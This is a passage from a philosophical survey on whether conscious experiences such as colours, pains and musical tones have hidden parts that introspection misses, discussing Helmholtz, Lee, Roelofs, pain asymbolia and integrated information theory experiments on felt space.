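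The open string vibrates at about 82 hertz and, more weakly, at multiples of that. A finger at the halfway point stops every vibration in which the string moves at that point, such as those at 82 and 247 hertz, and leaves those at 165, 330 and so on. Some of Dennett's listeners describe the resulting sound as the bottom falling out of the note. On the third plucking the string vibrates as it did on the first, so the change in what is heard must be in the listener.

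Dennett agrees that her experience has changed strikingly, but says that the complexity she now hears "was there all along", because the pattern of overtones was what let her recognise a guitar and not a lute or a harpsichord. His claim is weaker than Helmholtz's, though it sounds similar. He means that the listener was already responding to a complicated property of the sound, and does not say that her first experience contained a felt octave that she overlooked. James could agree, since he had explained the recognition of a friend's voice in the same way.

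A player can keep the octave from sounding at all by plucking the string exactly in the middle. Helmholtz observed that the string then sounds hollow or nasal, and a listener can hear this without knowing anything about overtones. So the octave must have affected how the string sounded to her when it was first plucked. But this change, like the change in a perfume that has lost its clove, fits Helmholtz's view and James's equally well.

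As with the chord, the listener cannot settle the matter from memory. James pointed out that thinking about a past toothache does not bring back the pain. The listener could pluck the string again and try to hear it as she did at first. If the octave seems to vanish, she may have stopped sensing it or only stopped attending to it. To find out which, she would have to listen for the octave, and doing so would lead her to hear it again.

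Helmholtz taught beginners to hear an overtone in a string's full note by moving gradually from one sound to the other. He touched the string with a soft brush and plucked it repeatedly, pressing more and more lightly until he took the brush away. The listener hears the isolated overtone first, then the fundamental gradually getting louder beneath it, and finally the full note, and she keeps track of the overtone throughout. This makes it hard to believe that the overtone leaves her experience as the full note returns. But it is evidence only about listeners who have followed the overtone all the way, and the beginner who hears an indivisible twang has not done so.

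Dennett thinks that once we know what the first listener responded to, what she could tell apart and what she could describe, there may be no further fact about whether the octave was "in" her experience. Helmholtz and James would both have rejected this, since each thought the other was wrong about what she felt.

### Lee's argument

In *The Microstructure of Experience*, Lee reconstructs the best argument he can find that hidden parts are impossible, and then rejects one of its premises. In plainer words than his, the argument is:

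1. If a person introspects an experience, she is in a position to know which experiences make it up.
2. If experiences have hidden parts, then experiences that people cannot introspect help to make up the ones they can.
3. Introspection does not put anyone in a position to know about such hidden experiences.
4. Therefore experiences do not have hidden parts.

Lee calls the first premise structure luminosity. It is a narrower version of luminosity, the principle that a person is in a position to know every fact about how her experience feels. Many philosophers reject the broader principle because of experiences that a person is not attending to, or that differ only slightly from others. Structure luminosity avoids most of these objections because it applies only to what makes up the experiences she is introspecting. It also covers simple experiences, so if nothing makes up her experience of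 red, she is in a position to know that too.

The second and third premises more or less follow from the meaning of "hidden" and a little ordinary introspection, so the argument depends on the first premise. That premise attracts people because experience seems to leave no room for a difference between appearance and reality. A straight stick can look bent in water, but it is hard to see how something could feel painful without being a pain.

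Lee answers that "appearance" can mean either how an experience feels or what the person is inclined to judge about it. A hidden part belongs to the appearance in the first sense, because it helps make the experience feel as it does. Hidden parts require only that the person can be ignorant or mistaken in her judgments about her experience, which she certainly can be.

James had made much the same distinction. He wrote that a man who decides he has been in love for weeks without knowing it is giving a name to a state that was fully conscious all along. So James accepted that people can have a feeling without knowing much about it, but denied that a feeling could contain other feelings. Lee's comparison with photographic layers does not meet this objection. The layers combine by acting together on a viewer. James thought every combination needs such an outside party, and an experience has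 no outside viewer. Lee has a better reply in another of his examples. A person's whole experience at a given moment includes what she sees and what she hears, and it does not seem to need an observer to put these together.

Lee offers three counterexamples to structure luminosity. One of them, the mosaic of small coloured squares, refutes the principle as he states it. But the viewer can easily tell that her view has parts, so an opponent could adopt a weaker principle, that anyone who introspects an experience can know whether it has parts at all. The mosaic is not a counterexample to this weaker principle, which would be enough to show that red has no parts.

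Flavour is also a possible counterexample to the weaker principle, since flavours can seem simple although taste and smell both contribute to them. Lee points out that even expert tasters cannot give a precise and complete list of the components. But the example works only if smell is part of the flavour experience, and pinching the nose shows only that smell is one of its causes. Lee's case against the principle therefore depends mostly on the remaining example, pain.

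He considers four replies to his argument:

- The examples may not be genuinely hidden parts, since people can learn to notice some of them. Lee agrees that they are borderline, but he needs them only to show that the first premise is false.
- People may know the parts of their experiences without having the right concepts for them. Lee answers that someone who believes in hidden parts could then say the same about those.
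- People may be in a position to know the parts in principle, even if they never could in practice. Lee defines hidden parts by what ordinary people can actually introspect, so in that case the first premise would no longer conflict with them.
- Taste and smell may be aspects of a flavour, which we arrive at by abstraction from the whole, and not things that make it up. Lee accepts this possibility and counts hidden aspects as hidden structure as well.

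The first three answers are convincing. The last makes his position easier to defend but weaker. A follower of Locke could agree that red has some aspect that nobody has noticed, as a person might see colours for years without thinking of saturation, and still insist that red has no parts.

### Pain that does not bother the patient

Doctors have found a few people who say that they feel pain but do not mind it, although most people would call pain a simple feeling. Their condition, pain asymbolia, results from damage to the insula (a region of cortex folded deep in the side of the brain), particularly the back of it. According to Lee, such a patient with a hand in ice water or on a hot stove reports the pain sensation but nothing unpleasant, and feels no urge to pull the hand away. Some smile while a doctor pricks them and willingly offer their hands for more tests.

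The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that ordinary pain has two components. The sensory component includes the burning or stabbing quality and its place in the body. The affective component is the unpleasantness that makes a person want the pain to stop. Patients with asymbolia have kept the sensory component but lost the affective one. Grahek wrote that pain seems simple but that its components, "much to our astonishment", can exist separately. People taking morphine sometimes report something similar.

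Markus Ploner, Hans-Joachim Freund and Alfons Schnitzler described what looks like the opposite case in 1999. A stroke had damaged the part of a 57-year-old man's cortex that processes touch. When they applied a laser to his affected hand at strengths that would normally hurt, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid. He could place it only somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He could not say what kind of feeling it was, and he rejected every word the researchers offered, including "hot", "burning" and "pain".

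Together, the cases seem to show that sensation and unpleasantness can each occur without the other. Neuropsychologists value such a pair because either case alone has a simpler explanation. If patients only ever lost the unpleasantness, brain damage might have left the sensation too weak to produce it. The man with the stroke makes that explanation less likely, since he found the laser unpleasant without the sensation that normally goes with it. However, he is only one patient, and he had trouble describing what he felt.

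If Grahek is right, pain is a much better candidate for hidden parts than red. Each component of pain comes close to passing Jakab's test of occurring without the rest, which colours have difficulty passing. Billions of people have attended closely to their pains, but only cases of brain damage showed that the components can be separated.

In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), Colin Klein argues against Grahek that these patients have lost a general ability to care about their bodies. They tend not to flinch at threatening gestures or react to spoken threats, neither of which causes pain. On his reading, their pain may be much the same as anyone else's, but their relation to it has changed. Someone who no longer cares what happens to her hand will not be troubled by a signal that something is wrong with it. If he is right, asymbolia gives us no reason to divide ordinary pain into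 two parts.

Klein's account explains the indifference to threats. Grahek's does not obviously do so, since a threat involves no sensation from which unpleasantness could be missing. Morphine is harder for Klein to explain, because people who take it may say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, yet they do not seem to have stopped caring about their bodies in general. Klein also needs a separate explanation for the man with the stroke. He could say that the man had an unpleasant feeling of some other kind, as a nauseated person does, and that nothing shows it was half of a pain.

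Lee thinks that his argument does not depend on winning this dispute. To save structure luminosity, its defenders must show that pain lacks the two components and that people are in a position to know this by introspection alone. Grahek and Klein have both felt pain but still rely on evidence from patients to argue their case, so introspection does not appear to have settled it. This is reasonable, though people sometimes fail to see what they are in a position to know because they are impatient or want to defend a theory.

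James could have objected instead that the patient with asymbolia has a new feeling, which she calls pain because it resembles ordinary pain in some ways. Two feelings can occur separately, but this does not prove that both are present when an ordinary person burns her hand. Still, the patient remembers what pain was like before her illness, and she says that she feels it now. The simplest explanation is that something in the old experience has survived.

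It is also unclear how hidden the components were. People with toothache commonly say both that it throbs and that it is awful, and they may be describing the two components without realising that one could occur without the other. If so, we already knew, more or less, that pain has two components, and the patients taught us that these are separable.

### The thesis of revelation

Many philosophers reject hidden parts because they accept the thesis of revelation, that having an experience reveals its nature. Philip Goff, whom Lee quotes, says that a person who attends to her pain knows exactly what it is, and that there is "nothing in any way hidden from you" about how she is feeling. Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, finds six claims under this heading, three denying that anything about an experience is hidden and three denying that anything about it is illusory.

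| Subject of the claim | Nothing is hidden | Nothing is illusory |
|---|---|---|
| Having a quality | If a person's experience has a quality, it seems to her to have it | If her experience seems to her to have a quality, it has it |
| Understanding a quality | Anyone who has the experience can form a concept of what it is like | Only someone who has the experience can form that concept |
| Knowing its nature | By reflecting on that concept, she can learn the quality's whole nature | Whatever this reflection presents as part of its nature really is |

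Hidden parts conflict most directly with the claim that a person can learn the whole nature of a quality. If red has a part that nobody can find, reflecting on red apparently doesn't reveal everything about what red is. David Lewis wrote in 1995 that if people know exactly what their qualia are, nothing essential about those qualia can be hidden, so "if they seem simple, they are simple". Lewis, a physicalist, drew the opposite conclusion from Goff and took this as a reason to deny that people know exactly what their qualia are.

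Goff has a reason to keep the revelation thesis that is unrelated to hidden parts. Philosophers who think that consciousness is more than physical often argue that they can conceive of pain without any brain process, and conclude that it could exist without one. That step is risky unless their idea of pain captures its whole nature. People who did not know the nature of water could imagine it without hydrogen, but they would have been wrong to conclude that water could exist without hydrogen. Goff therefore argues that these philosophers need the last two claims in the table. Someone who isn't persuaded by their arguments has one less reason to believe in revelation, but may still find it obvious that the nature of a pain cannot be hidden from the person feeling it.

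Roelofs wants to accept both revelation and hidden parts, because a form of panpsychism, the view that basic physical things are conscious, requires both. One of Roelofs's replies concerns the impression that red is perfectly smooth and uniform. A stick in water goes on looking bent however long someone thinks about it. But a speech that seems beautiful at first may seem saccharine once the listener has thought about it, because she had only misjudged something that was easy to misjudge. Roelofs proposes that experience never misleads people as the stick does, but that they readily misinterpret it. When they find no parts in an experience, they easily conclude that it has none.

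Roelofs is right that someone who finds no parts in an experience of black need not conclude that it has none. But some people will say that red positively looks uniform to them, as a painted wall does, and that they have not inferred this. Roelofs accepts that such experiences have a distinctive feel, but argues that it is the feel of parts the person cannot tell apart.

Another reply is that someone can know the whole nature of one thing and still be unable to work out how it relates to something whose nature she does not know. A person who fully understands squares but has never learned what a triangle is does not know that a diagonal divides a square into two triangles. Roelofs suggests that, in the same way, someone could know the whole nature of red without knowing which experiences make it up, because she is not acquainted with those experiences on their own.

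This explains why she could not name the ingredients, but it explains less well why she should think there are none. Someone who understands squares knows that they can be divided, whatever she calls the pieces. If red had parts by its nature, it seems she should be able to tell that it had some. Roelofs can answer that red does not have those parts by its nature. Two experiences might have exactly the same quality but different parts, as two walls can have the same shape but different bricks. But then a person learns rather little about any particular experience of red from knowing the nature of red, and Goff's claim that nothing is hidden becomes much weaker.

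Roelofs also argues that people may have experiences they cannot attend to. Ferrets presumably have experiences but cannot form concepts of them, and nobody thinks that this hides a ferret's experiences from it in a troubling way. Likewise, a tired or drunk person may be almost unable to attend to a faint patch at the edge of her vision. The claims in the table are plausible only for someone who has the necessary concepts and can attend to the experience.

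Roelofs calls two experiences confused, for a particular person, if she cannot attend to one without attending to the other. An untrained coffee drinker may experience all the tastes and aromas that an expert does, but be unable to attend to the bitterness separately. Roelofs calls the confusion shallow if she could remove it by resting, concentrating or learning some new concepts, and robust if it would persist even under ideal conditions. An intermediate kind ends only once she has experienced one of the ingredients by itself. Roelofs's example is an imaginary person who recovers from pain asymbolia and finds that she can now attend to the sensory side of an ordinary pain.

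If Helmholtz's account applies to her, Dennett's guitar player had an experience with a part she could not notice. She could not separate the octave from the rest of the note until she had heard it alone. Helmholtz's later rule, that listeners can pick out only overtones they have already heard separately, would make this normal for musical sounds. It would also explain why people cannot pick out the ingredients of red, if it has any. A player can isolate the octave with one finger, but nobody knows how to show a person one ingredient of red without the others.

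Revelation has more force against the idea that very different qualities share the same few ingredients, because here people are acquainted with both of the things they compare. Goff says that the experience of red and the experience of mint have nothing in common. If a person knows the natures of both, she should be able to tell whether he is right. Roelofs finds this the hardest objection to answer and suggests that people may fail to recognise a likeness if they have never experienced its basis on its own. Sam Coleman makes the bolder suggestion that one could pass from tastes to sounds and from sounds to colours in tiny steps, as one can round the colour circle.

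Lee offers a small piece of further evidence for hidden parts. People tend to match bright lights with high notes, although the two seem to share no noticeable feature. If people match them because the experiences are alike, and if likeness requires a common feature, then that feature must be hidden. Both conditions are open to doubt. People may have learned the match from the world, or may connect the two because words like "high" have more than one sense. And James denied that things must share a part to be alike, so he could accept that lemonade tastes like both lemon and sugar without concluding that its taste has parts.

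Roelofs acknowledges that a person could not discover robust confusion by introspection, since she would have nothing to contrast it with. Köhler's complaint therefore applies here too, because people would give the same reports about red whether or not it had robustly confused parts. Lee hopes that training, drugs or changes to the brain may one day improve people's introspection, but he sees that researchers would have to know whether they had improved a person's introspection or altered her experience. Titchener's training had already raised the same difficulty.

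## Explanations of why introspection misses the structure

Roelofs's phrase "robust confusion" describes a person who can never attend to the parts of a quality separately, but it does not explain why. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several explanations, which place the obstacle at different points between the stimulus and the person's report and so make different predictions about what practice could achieve.

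### There is nothing to find

Locke's explanation is that red seems to have no parts because it has none. Metzinger and Walde describe a modern version of this idea from Zoltan Jakab. Some mental states map the structure of what they represent, as a picture of a triangle includes its three sides. Jakab thinks that an experience of pure red only signals that red is there, much as a dashboard light signals low oil without showing how the engine is built. Such an experience has no structure to put into words, which Jakab thinks is why nobody can describe red to a person who has never seen it.

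Metzinger and Walde reply that people could not describe red even if it had structure. If red consisted of two ingredients, Z3 and Z4, someone could say so, but a listener would still need to know what Z3 is like. If Z3 is simple, nobody can describe it. If it has ingredients of its own, the same problem arises for them. A description can say how the ingredients fit together, but the listener must already know some of them from experience. They are right, so the impossibility of describing red to a blind person is not evidence that red is simple.

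G. E. Moore's observation about blue is sometimes used in a similar way. He wrote that when we try to introspect the sensation of blue, we find only the blue, and the sensing itself seems "diaphanous". Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. *Sensing Qualia* uses it to criticise IIT, arguing that introspection reveals only the quality a person experiences, not further properties such as the relations that IIT researchers report finding in felt space.

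But transparency does not support the claim that qualities are simple. Gilbert Harman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predicted that anyone who looks at a tree and tries to attend to her experience will find only features of the tree. If he is right, she learns about the tree's green but nothing about the make-up of her experience, which might be simple or complicated. Some philosophers also doubt that experience is always transparent, because people can attend to blurriness, or to the lights they see when they press on their eyes, without taking these for features of objects.

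If qualities have no parts, practice cannot reveal any, and a listener who learns to hear an overtone must have acquired a new experience, as James thought. This view fits the evidence on colour well. It fits pain less well, because after some kinds of brain damage the sensation or its unpleasantness seems to occur without the other. The view is false of felt space, but a follower of Locke can accept that, since Locke made the claim about qualities such as red, not about whole scenes.

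### Attention has nothing to select

Another explanation is that red may have parts, but attention cannot reach them the way it reaches regions of felt space. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* gives the example of five dashed outlines that flash briefly on a blank screen. There are ten distances between pairs of outlines, plus the distances from each outline to the edges of the screen. A viewer can estimate any one of these distances if asked to attend to it, but she cannot report them all from one flash. She can attend to only a few spots at a time, but she knows where to direct her attention next.

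Place and time cannot be attention's only guides, though, because a musician can attend to one note of a chord even when all the notes come from the same piano at the same moment. She seems to select it by pitch. Attention can also select something that never occurs alone. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* acknowledges that nobody can experience visual space without any colour, yet people can attend to where something is and ignore its colour. They can also attend to how bright a red is and ignore its hue. The explanation therefore has to claim that the brain has no way of emphasising one ingredient of red over another, which is a stronger claim than that the ingredients always occur together.

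If this is right, observers should find an ingredient more easily when an experimenter makes it come and go separately, even if they learn no new concepts. This happens with heat, where observers notice the cold as it arrives, and with a partial that an experimenter switches on and off. It does not happen with colour. If an experimenter keeps the green light in a yellow mixture steady and switches the red light on and off, the patch changes between yellow and green, and the observer never sees any red. The experimenter does not know how to separate the ingredients of the colour itself, if it has any.

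Grasso and colleagues accept a version of this explanation, since they say that the structure they conjecture for colours lies beneath what people can attend to. Their treatment of objects suggests that attention is not the only obstacle. When a child learns to read, she starts to see a mark on the page as an example of the letter "s", alongside other shapes that are also an "s". They think people usually do not notice this binding of a particular shape to a general concept until they learn a new concept. The child could already attend to the mark, but she lacked the concept. Hendren and colleagues also list limits besides attention, because someone analysing an experience must hold it in working memory, reason about it and imagine how it might have been different. A person can at least try to imagine a space whose regions do not overlap, but she does not know what to leave out when she tries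 to imagine red differently.

Like Locke's explanation, the attention explanation predicts that introspection will find no parts in red, so it is more plausible than Locke's only if there is independent evidence that red has parts.

### The ingredients never reach judgement

Aydede and Güzeldere (2005), in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, explain why something complicated can seem simple to the person who detects it. They start from the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between two ways a signal carries information. A signal carries its most specific information in digital form, and whatever follows from that in analog form. For example, a photograph of a cube carries very specific information about the cube's size, colour and position. It follows that the object is a cube with six faces and eight corners, so the photograph carries that information in analog form.

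Suppose a buzzer connected to a camera sounds only when the camera detects a scene exactly like the one in the photograph. The buzz carries all the information that the photograph does, because it never sounds unless there is a cube of that size and colour in that position. But someone who hears only the buzz cannot work out that the scene contains a cube. In Aydede and Güzeldere's terms, both signals carry the analog information, but only the photograph carries it in a form that lets people extract it.

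They then imagine a device that shows a green light for any square and a red light for any circle. It has to use information about sides, corners and curves to tell the shapes apart, but the lights convey none of it. If the device had concepts acquired only from its lights, it would treat "square" and "circle" as simple qualities. One could even wonder whether circles might look to it the way squares do now, just as philosophers wonder whether one person's red might be another's green.

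Human beings are like this device for colour but not for shape. People cannot see a square without seeing its sides and corners, so that information stays available to them. On Aydede and Güzeldere's account, a shade of red corresponds to a set of surface properties, each a ratio between the percentages of light that the surface reflects at three wavelengths. A person experiences the shade when a surface with one of these properties is present, but cannot extract the percentages from the experience.

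They argue that any creature with senses must have some qualities that always seem simple. If every feature of its experience revealed its own components, those components would need features that revealed theirs, and so on without end. Some features must therefore carry information without revealing how it is made up. This is a good argument, but it does not identify which qualities will seem simple or settle whether an apparently simple quality has felt parts.

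Introspection is no more informative on this account, because it uses the same concepts as perception. A person's concept of red responds to tomatoes by responding to the experiences they cause. She applies the concept to the tomato when she looks at it and to her experience when she introspects. Aydede and Güzeldere think children learn to introspect in this way at about three or four, after they have acquired concepts such as belief. The concept represents the tomato's red as simple, so it also represents the experience as simple, although the brain state behind it is complicated. Using one concept for both also explains why introspecting a colour seems to bring people back to the colour of the object.

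The account also explains similarity ratings. Applying the concept of red rules out orange, blue and the other alternatives, and people can judge the relations among these states even though they cannot judge their make-up. A person can therefore place red closer to orange than to blue without knowing of any ingredient that red and orange share.

However, as with odour mixtures, an experience has hidden parts only if the ingredients are present in it and are lost when the person forms a judgement. Aydede and Güzeldere explain why a complicated brain state seems simple, but it would also seem simple if the ingredients were lost before they reached experience. A follower of Locke could therefore accept their whole account and still hold that red, as people experience it, has no parts.

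Aydede and Güzeldere's explanation predicts that practice can reveal ingredients only if the relevant information reaches judgement in a usable form. This agrees with the findings on mixtures, since no observer learns to see the red light in a matched yellow, and listeners have trouble picking out high partials that the ear does not fully separate. The explanation is less informative about pain. Aydede and Güzeldere hold that pain carries little usable information about damage to the body, but this does not settle whether the sensation and its unpleasantness are separate components.

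### Memory and concepts are coarser than perception

Metzinger and Walde discuss a limit on memory that Diana Raffman has pointed out. Someone who sees two slightly different shades of turquoise side by side can tell them apart, but if she sees only one of them, she cannot say after a short break which it was. Metzinger and Walde conclude that people cannot form concepts of most of the shades they see, because applying a concept requires recognising the same thing again. Such a shade is ineffable in a strong sense, since a person has no word for it and cannot think about it once it has gone.

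They therefore distinguish what is indivisible for attention from what is indivisible for thought. We can attend to thousands of exact shades but can reliably identify only four in thought (pure red, yellow, green and blue). The number four is doubtful, because Bosten and Lawrance-Owen found that people chose intermediate hues as consistently as pure ones. But the general limit on thought does not depend on the exact number.

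Coarse concepts explain why people cannot say exactly which red they saw yesterday, but not why they find no parts in the red they are looking at now. Aydede and Güzeldere point out that the concept of red groups together different shades of red. Someone who confuses two shades has therefore lost the difference between two whole colours, not the ingredients of either. Metzinger and Walde suggest that people can refine their experience of colour by learning to paint or by spending time in a rainforest or the Antarctic. Such practice may help a person tell more shades apart without revealing parts in any of them.

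Poor memory could still make hidden parts harder to discover. To recognise that red and purple share an ingredient, an observer would have to identify it in both, and she may be unable to do so unless she sees the two colours together. With odours, though, poor memory explains only some of people's failures to name the ingredients of a mixture.

Metzinger and Walde conclude that introspection alone cannot produce a science of exact shades, and that researchers need brain measurements to tell when a shade recurs. Their conclusion seems right for shades that nobody can recognise, but it gives no reason to expect that a shade has parts.

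### Observers lack concepts they could learn

The most optimistic explanation comes from Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*. He argued that people learn to introspect by learning the psychological vocabulary of their language, so better concepts would let them notice more. A child hears a symphony as a seamless whole, but forty years later, as its conductor, he hears identifiable chords that support a melody. Churchland also claimed that a wine taster who knows chemistry can distinguish 15 or 20 components, including ethanol, glycol and tannin, and estimate the amount of each. Someone trained in an advanced neuroscience might similarly learn to introspect the activity of particular nerve pathways.

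Churchland applied this to Mary, an imaginary scientist Frank Jackson invented to argue that physical science leaves something out. Mary has lived in a black-and-white room and knows everything about the brain, but she has never seen red. Churchland suggested that on first seeing red she might use her neuroscience to recognise the experience, for example as the state in which certain cells fire 90 times a second. He compared her to a skilled musician who has never heard a particular unusual chord. The musician can imagine the sound from the chord's name and then pick it out when someone plays three or four chords.

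One objection to comparing colours with chords is that a chord has audible parts and a colour does not. Churchland replied that a chord also seems to have no parts until the listener has some musical education. He thought colours might literally be "three-element chords in some neural medium", because Edwin Land's theory of colour vision specified each colour by how much light a surface reflects at three wavelengths.

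The reply shows that a first impression of simplicity can be mistaken, but Churchland's examples involve two different kinds of learning. A conductor learns to pick out the notes within a chord. Someone who learns to describe a room's temperature by the average energy of its air molecules learns a new way to describe the warmth she could already feel, but doesn't discover parts in it. Mary's recognition of red would be like the second case, since knowing how often some cells fire would let her identify the whole experience but would not help her distinguish parts within it.

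Land's three values do not solve this problem. White paper reflects over 80 per cent of the light at each of the three wavelengths, so on Churchland's proposal white would be a chord with all three notes sounding strongly. But an observer cannot learn from the theory what to look for in white, and the values may be dimensions along which colours vary rather than ingredients of them. Later stages of the visual system also compare signals from different types of cone, so the separate values may never become available to judgement.

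Churchland expected training to help with every sense, but he offered his cases as illustrations and did not test them. His example of the taster now seems to exaggerate what a person can find in one sip, because trained people can seldom identify more than four odours in a mixture.

### Where practice helps

The results of training differ from one sense to another.

| Sense | What practice has done | What it has not done |
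|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Helped listeners pick out notes, some overtones and difference tones | Let them hear out every partial in a note |
| Smell | Made people better at telling mixtures apart | Raised the number of odours they can identify much above four |
| Temperature | Helped observers notice cold as a surface grew hot | Shown that ordinary heat contains felt cold |
| Colour | Let observers make fine and consistent comparisons | Produced agreement on a part of any hue |

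For pain there is no comparable record of training, and the best evidence that it has separable components comes from patients.

Locke's explanation predicts that practice never reveals a part, and Churchland's predicts that people should make progress wherever they have good concepts. The results best fit Aydede and Güzeldere's account, because practice has helped most in hearing, where the ear keeps many of the ingredients separate, and not at all with lights that the eye has already combined. But their account needs to be supplemented by others, because a beginner with a normal ear already receives the information about an overtone and still does not notice it. She must lack a way of directing attention to it or an idea of what to listen for. Helmholtz's practice of first sounding the overtone alone supplies both.

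The explanation may not be the same for all the senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel denies that introspection is a single faculty. He compares it to taking in a poster at a scientific conference, which people do with whatever abilities suit the occasion. On this view, people may miss a note, forget a shade and fail to detect a light in a mixture for largely unrelated reasons.

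### How far to trust introspection

Philosophers also disagree about how reliable introspection is in general. Schwitzgebel, a leading pessimist, thinks people make "gross, enduring mistakes" about their current experience even when they reflect carefully. He suspects they remain confident partly because nobody corrects them. Bayne replies to several of his arguments in *Introspective Insecurity*.

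One argument that introspection is poor rests on questions people struggle to answer. Schwitzgebel asks readers to picture the front of their house and say whether the chimney stays vivid while they attend to the door, and whether the edges of the image have any colour before they think about it. Bayne suggests that such images may be unstable and change with the purpose for which someone forms them, so the difficulty may come from the image as well as from poor introspection. Schwitzgebel also cites disputes, such as whether thinking has a feel of its own beyond inner speech and imagery. Bayne thinks the two sides may be using the phrase "what it is like" differently. Similarly, Hering and Brentano may have meant different things when they said that a colour looked mixed.

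Bayne's best reply is that people who cannot identify the playing card away from the centre of gaze correctly report during the test that they do not see it clearly. Their mistake was a general belief about their vision that they had formed earlier. The test therefore discredits that belief only if we trust what people say about their experience while they are looking.

In 2010 Bayne and Maja Spener defended a position between trusting and distrusting introspection. They argued that some introspective judgements are easy and others are hard, and that we should not generalise from either group to all of them. They call a judgement scaffolded if the person is also disposed to make a matching judgement about the world. Someone who judges that she has an experience of a red tomato is normally ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. Someone who only imagines the tomato has no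 such support, so her judgement about her experience is freestanding and probably less secure.

This distinction helps to explain why chords have been easier to study than colours. A listener who says that she hears three notes is usually also ready to say that three notes are sounding, and an experimenter can check that. A person who looks at a tomato and judges that she sees red has similar support, but her further judgement that the red has no parts is freestanding, because nothing about the tomato corresponds to it. The reliability of everyday colour reports therefore does little to support that further judgement. Scaffolding also has a drawback, since a listener who relies on the number of notes that are sounding may be committing Titchener's stimulus error.

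Bayne is sympathetic to a moderate optimism, on which people who can introspect can normally single out each of their experiences from the others. He argues that a state nobody could single out would be nothing to the person who had it. This is a reasonable objection to positing an experience confined to an early stage of vision. It is weaker against hidden parts of experiences, because the person could single out the whole experience and would notice the difference a hidden part made to it, even though she could not attend to the part.

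A person's false report about her experience may conflict with what she says during a test, or careful observers may contradict one another. Someone who merely misses a part leaves no such sign, because her report that she finds none is true. Bayne rightly treats agreement between people as some evidence that introspection is trustworthy, but people would also agree that red seems simple if they all had the same limits of attention or discarded the same information. Schwitzgebel's examples of error do not directly support hidden parts either, since they concern false beliefs rather than overlooked parts.

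## What the limits mean for theories of consciousness

People's agreement that red seems simple doesn't show which theory of consciousness is correct, but the theories require different things of red. Integrated information theory (IIT) requires it to have a structure. The views of many panpsychists require it to have parts that are themselves experiences, and illusionism requires introspection to be mistaken about it. Theories on which consciousness depends on sharing or monitoring information don't require hidden parts, but they have to explain where in the brain the similarity between red and orange arises.

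### From experience to causes and effects

IIT researchers start from features they think every experience must have, such as being unified and having distinguishable parts. They then ask what a physical system would need in order to have those features. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, answer in terms of cause-effect power, which a system has if its units affect one another.

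To find the structure of causes and effects in a network, a researcher treats each unit (such as a neuron or a small cluster of neurons) as on or off. She takes every group of units and asks what its present state implies about the network a moment earlier and a moment later. If she could learn as much from the group's parts separately, she discards the group. Otherwise it counts as a distinction. Two distinctions are related if their causes or effects overlap. The distinctions and relations together form the cause-effect structure, and the central conjecture of integrated information theory is that an experience is identical to such a structure.

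Suppose five units, A to E, stand in a row, and each has links in both directions with its neighbours. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that in simple networks of this kind a group of units is indivisible only if every way of dividing it cuts a direct link. BCD meets this condition, but ACD does not, because A has no direct link to C or D. Of the 31 possible groups, only the 15 unbroken stretches of the row are indivisible. These groups include, overlap and join one another just as the stretches of a printed line do. For example, BC and CD overlap on C and together make up BCD. A two-dimensional grid gives the corresponding regions of a flat surface. IIT researchers propose that the regions people find in felt space are the indivisible groups in a grid of neurons.

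For temporal flow, the links run only one way. Grasso and colleagues compare the group CDE in a row with two-way links and in a row with one-way links. In the two-way row, the group's causes and effects lie in C, D and E. In the one-way row, its causes lie in D and E and its effects in C and D, so it points along the row, as a moment seems to point from now towards then.

Barrett and colleagues, who criticise other parts of IIT, call these accounts a notable achievement and say that no other major theory of consciousness has anything like them. The praise is fair, because a few rules about causes yield a detailed match with what people notice. But the researchers who developed the accounts chose grids knowing which features of experience they had to match, and have shown the match only in small simulated networks. Much of the visual cortex is organised as a grid, and damage to part of it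 removes part of the visual field, but any theory in which the brain uses a map of the visual field would predict this. Tononi and Boly acknowledge that there is no clear evidence yet about the brain basis of temporal flow.

Nobody can calculate the cause-effect structure of a real brain. Barrett and colleagues add that Φ, the theory's measure of the total amount of consciousness, is not well defined for real physical systems. The accounts of space and time avoid this problem because a researcher needs to know only which groups she can split in the simulated networks.

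### Changing felt space by changing connections

IIT has the unusual consequence that changing the connections between neurons should change experience, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Song, Haun and Tononi (2017), in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, tried to test this with 30 people. They flashed two dots at the same time, one above the other, to the right of where the participant was looking, 275 times in each two-minute session. In cats, this kind of training strengthens the sideways connections between the neurons that respond to the two places. If felt distance depends on these connections, the two places should look closer together after training. Participants compared the distance between two dots on the trained side with the distance between two dots on the untrained side.

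Dots at the trained places did look closer together. The effect was largest when the dots were 4.4 degrees apart, where distances shrank by 3.5 per cent on average, and smaller when they were much nearer together or further apart. Song and colleagues also found the separation at which each participant showed the largest effect, and reported a contraction of 7.2 per cent there. The lower figure is safer, since picking each person's best result tends to exaggerate the average. Dots slightly outside the trained places also looked closer together.

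The experimenters could not observe whether the training strengthened any connections in their participants. They also could not rule out changes in attention or in the signals arriving from the eye, though they argue that neither would explain why the effect peaked at a middle distance. Zimmermann (2023), in *Repulsive Aftereffects of Visual Space*, found that adapting to a stimulus can alter perceived distance. Dots inside the adapted area looked too close together, and dots on either side of it looked too far apart. Adaptation might therefore explain some of the contraction, but dots outside the trained places should then have looked further apart, and they did not. Even if sideways connections do affect felt distance, this would support any theory on which they help the brain estimate distance, not only IIT.

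IIT researchers have since joined supporters of two rival theories in a stricter test. Damage to the visual cortex can leave a person blind in one region of the visual field, called a scotoma. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a patient sees two pairs of dots, one after the other, for about four-tenths of a second each. The two dots of one pair lie on either side of the scotoma, and the other pair lies in the intact part of the field. The patient says which two dots are further apart, and the computer adjusts the spacing of the intact pair until the two distances look equal.

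| Theory | What damage to the early visual cortex does | Predicted judgement across the scotoma |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | It destroys part of felt space | The dots look too close together |
| Active inference | It removes input, but the brain still infers the whole of space from other evidence | The distance looks normal |
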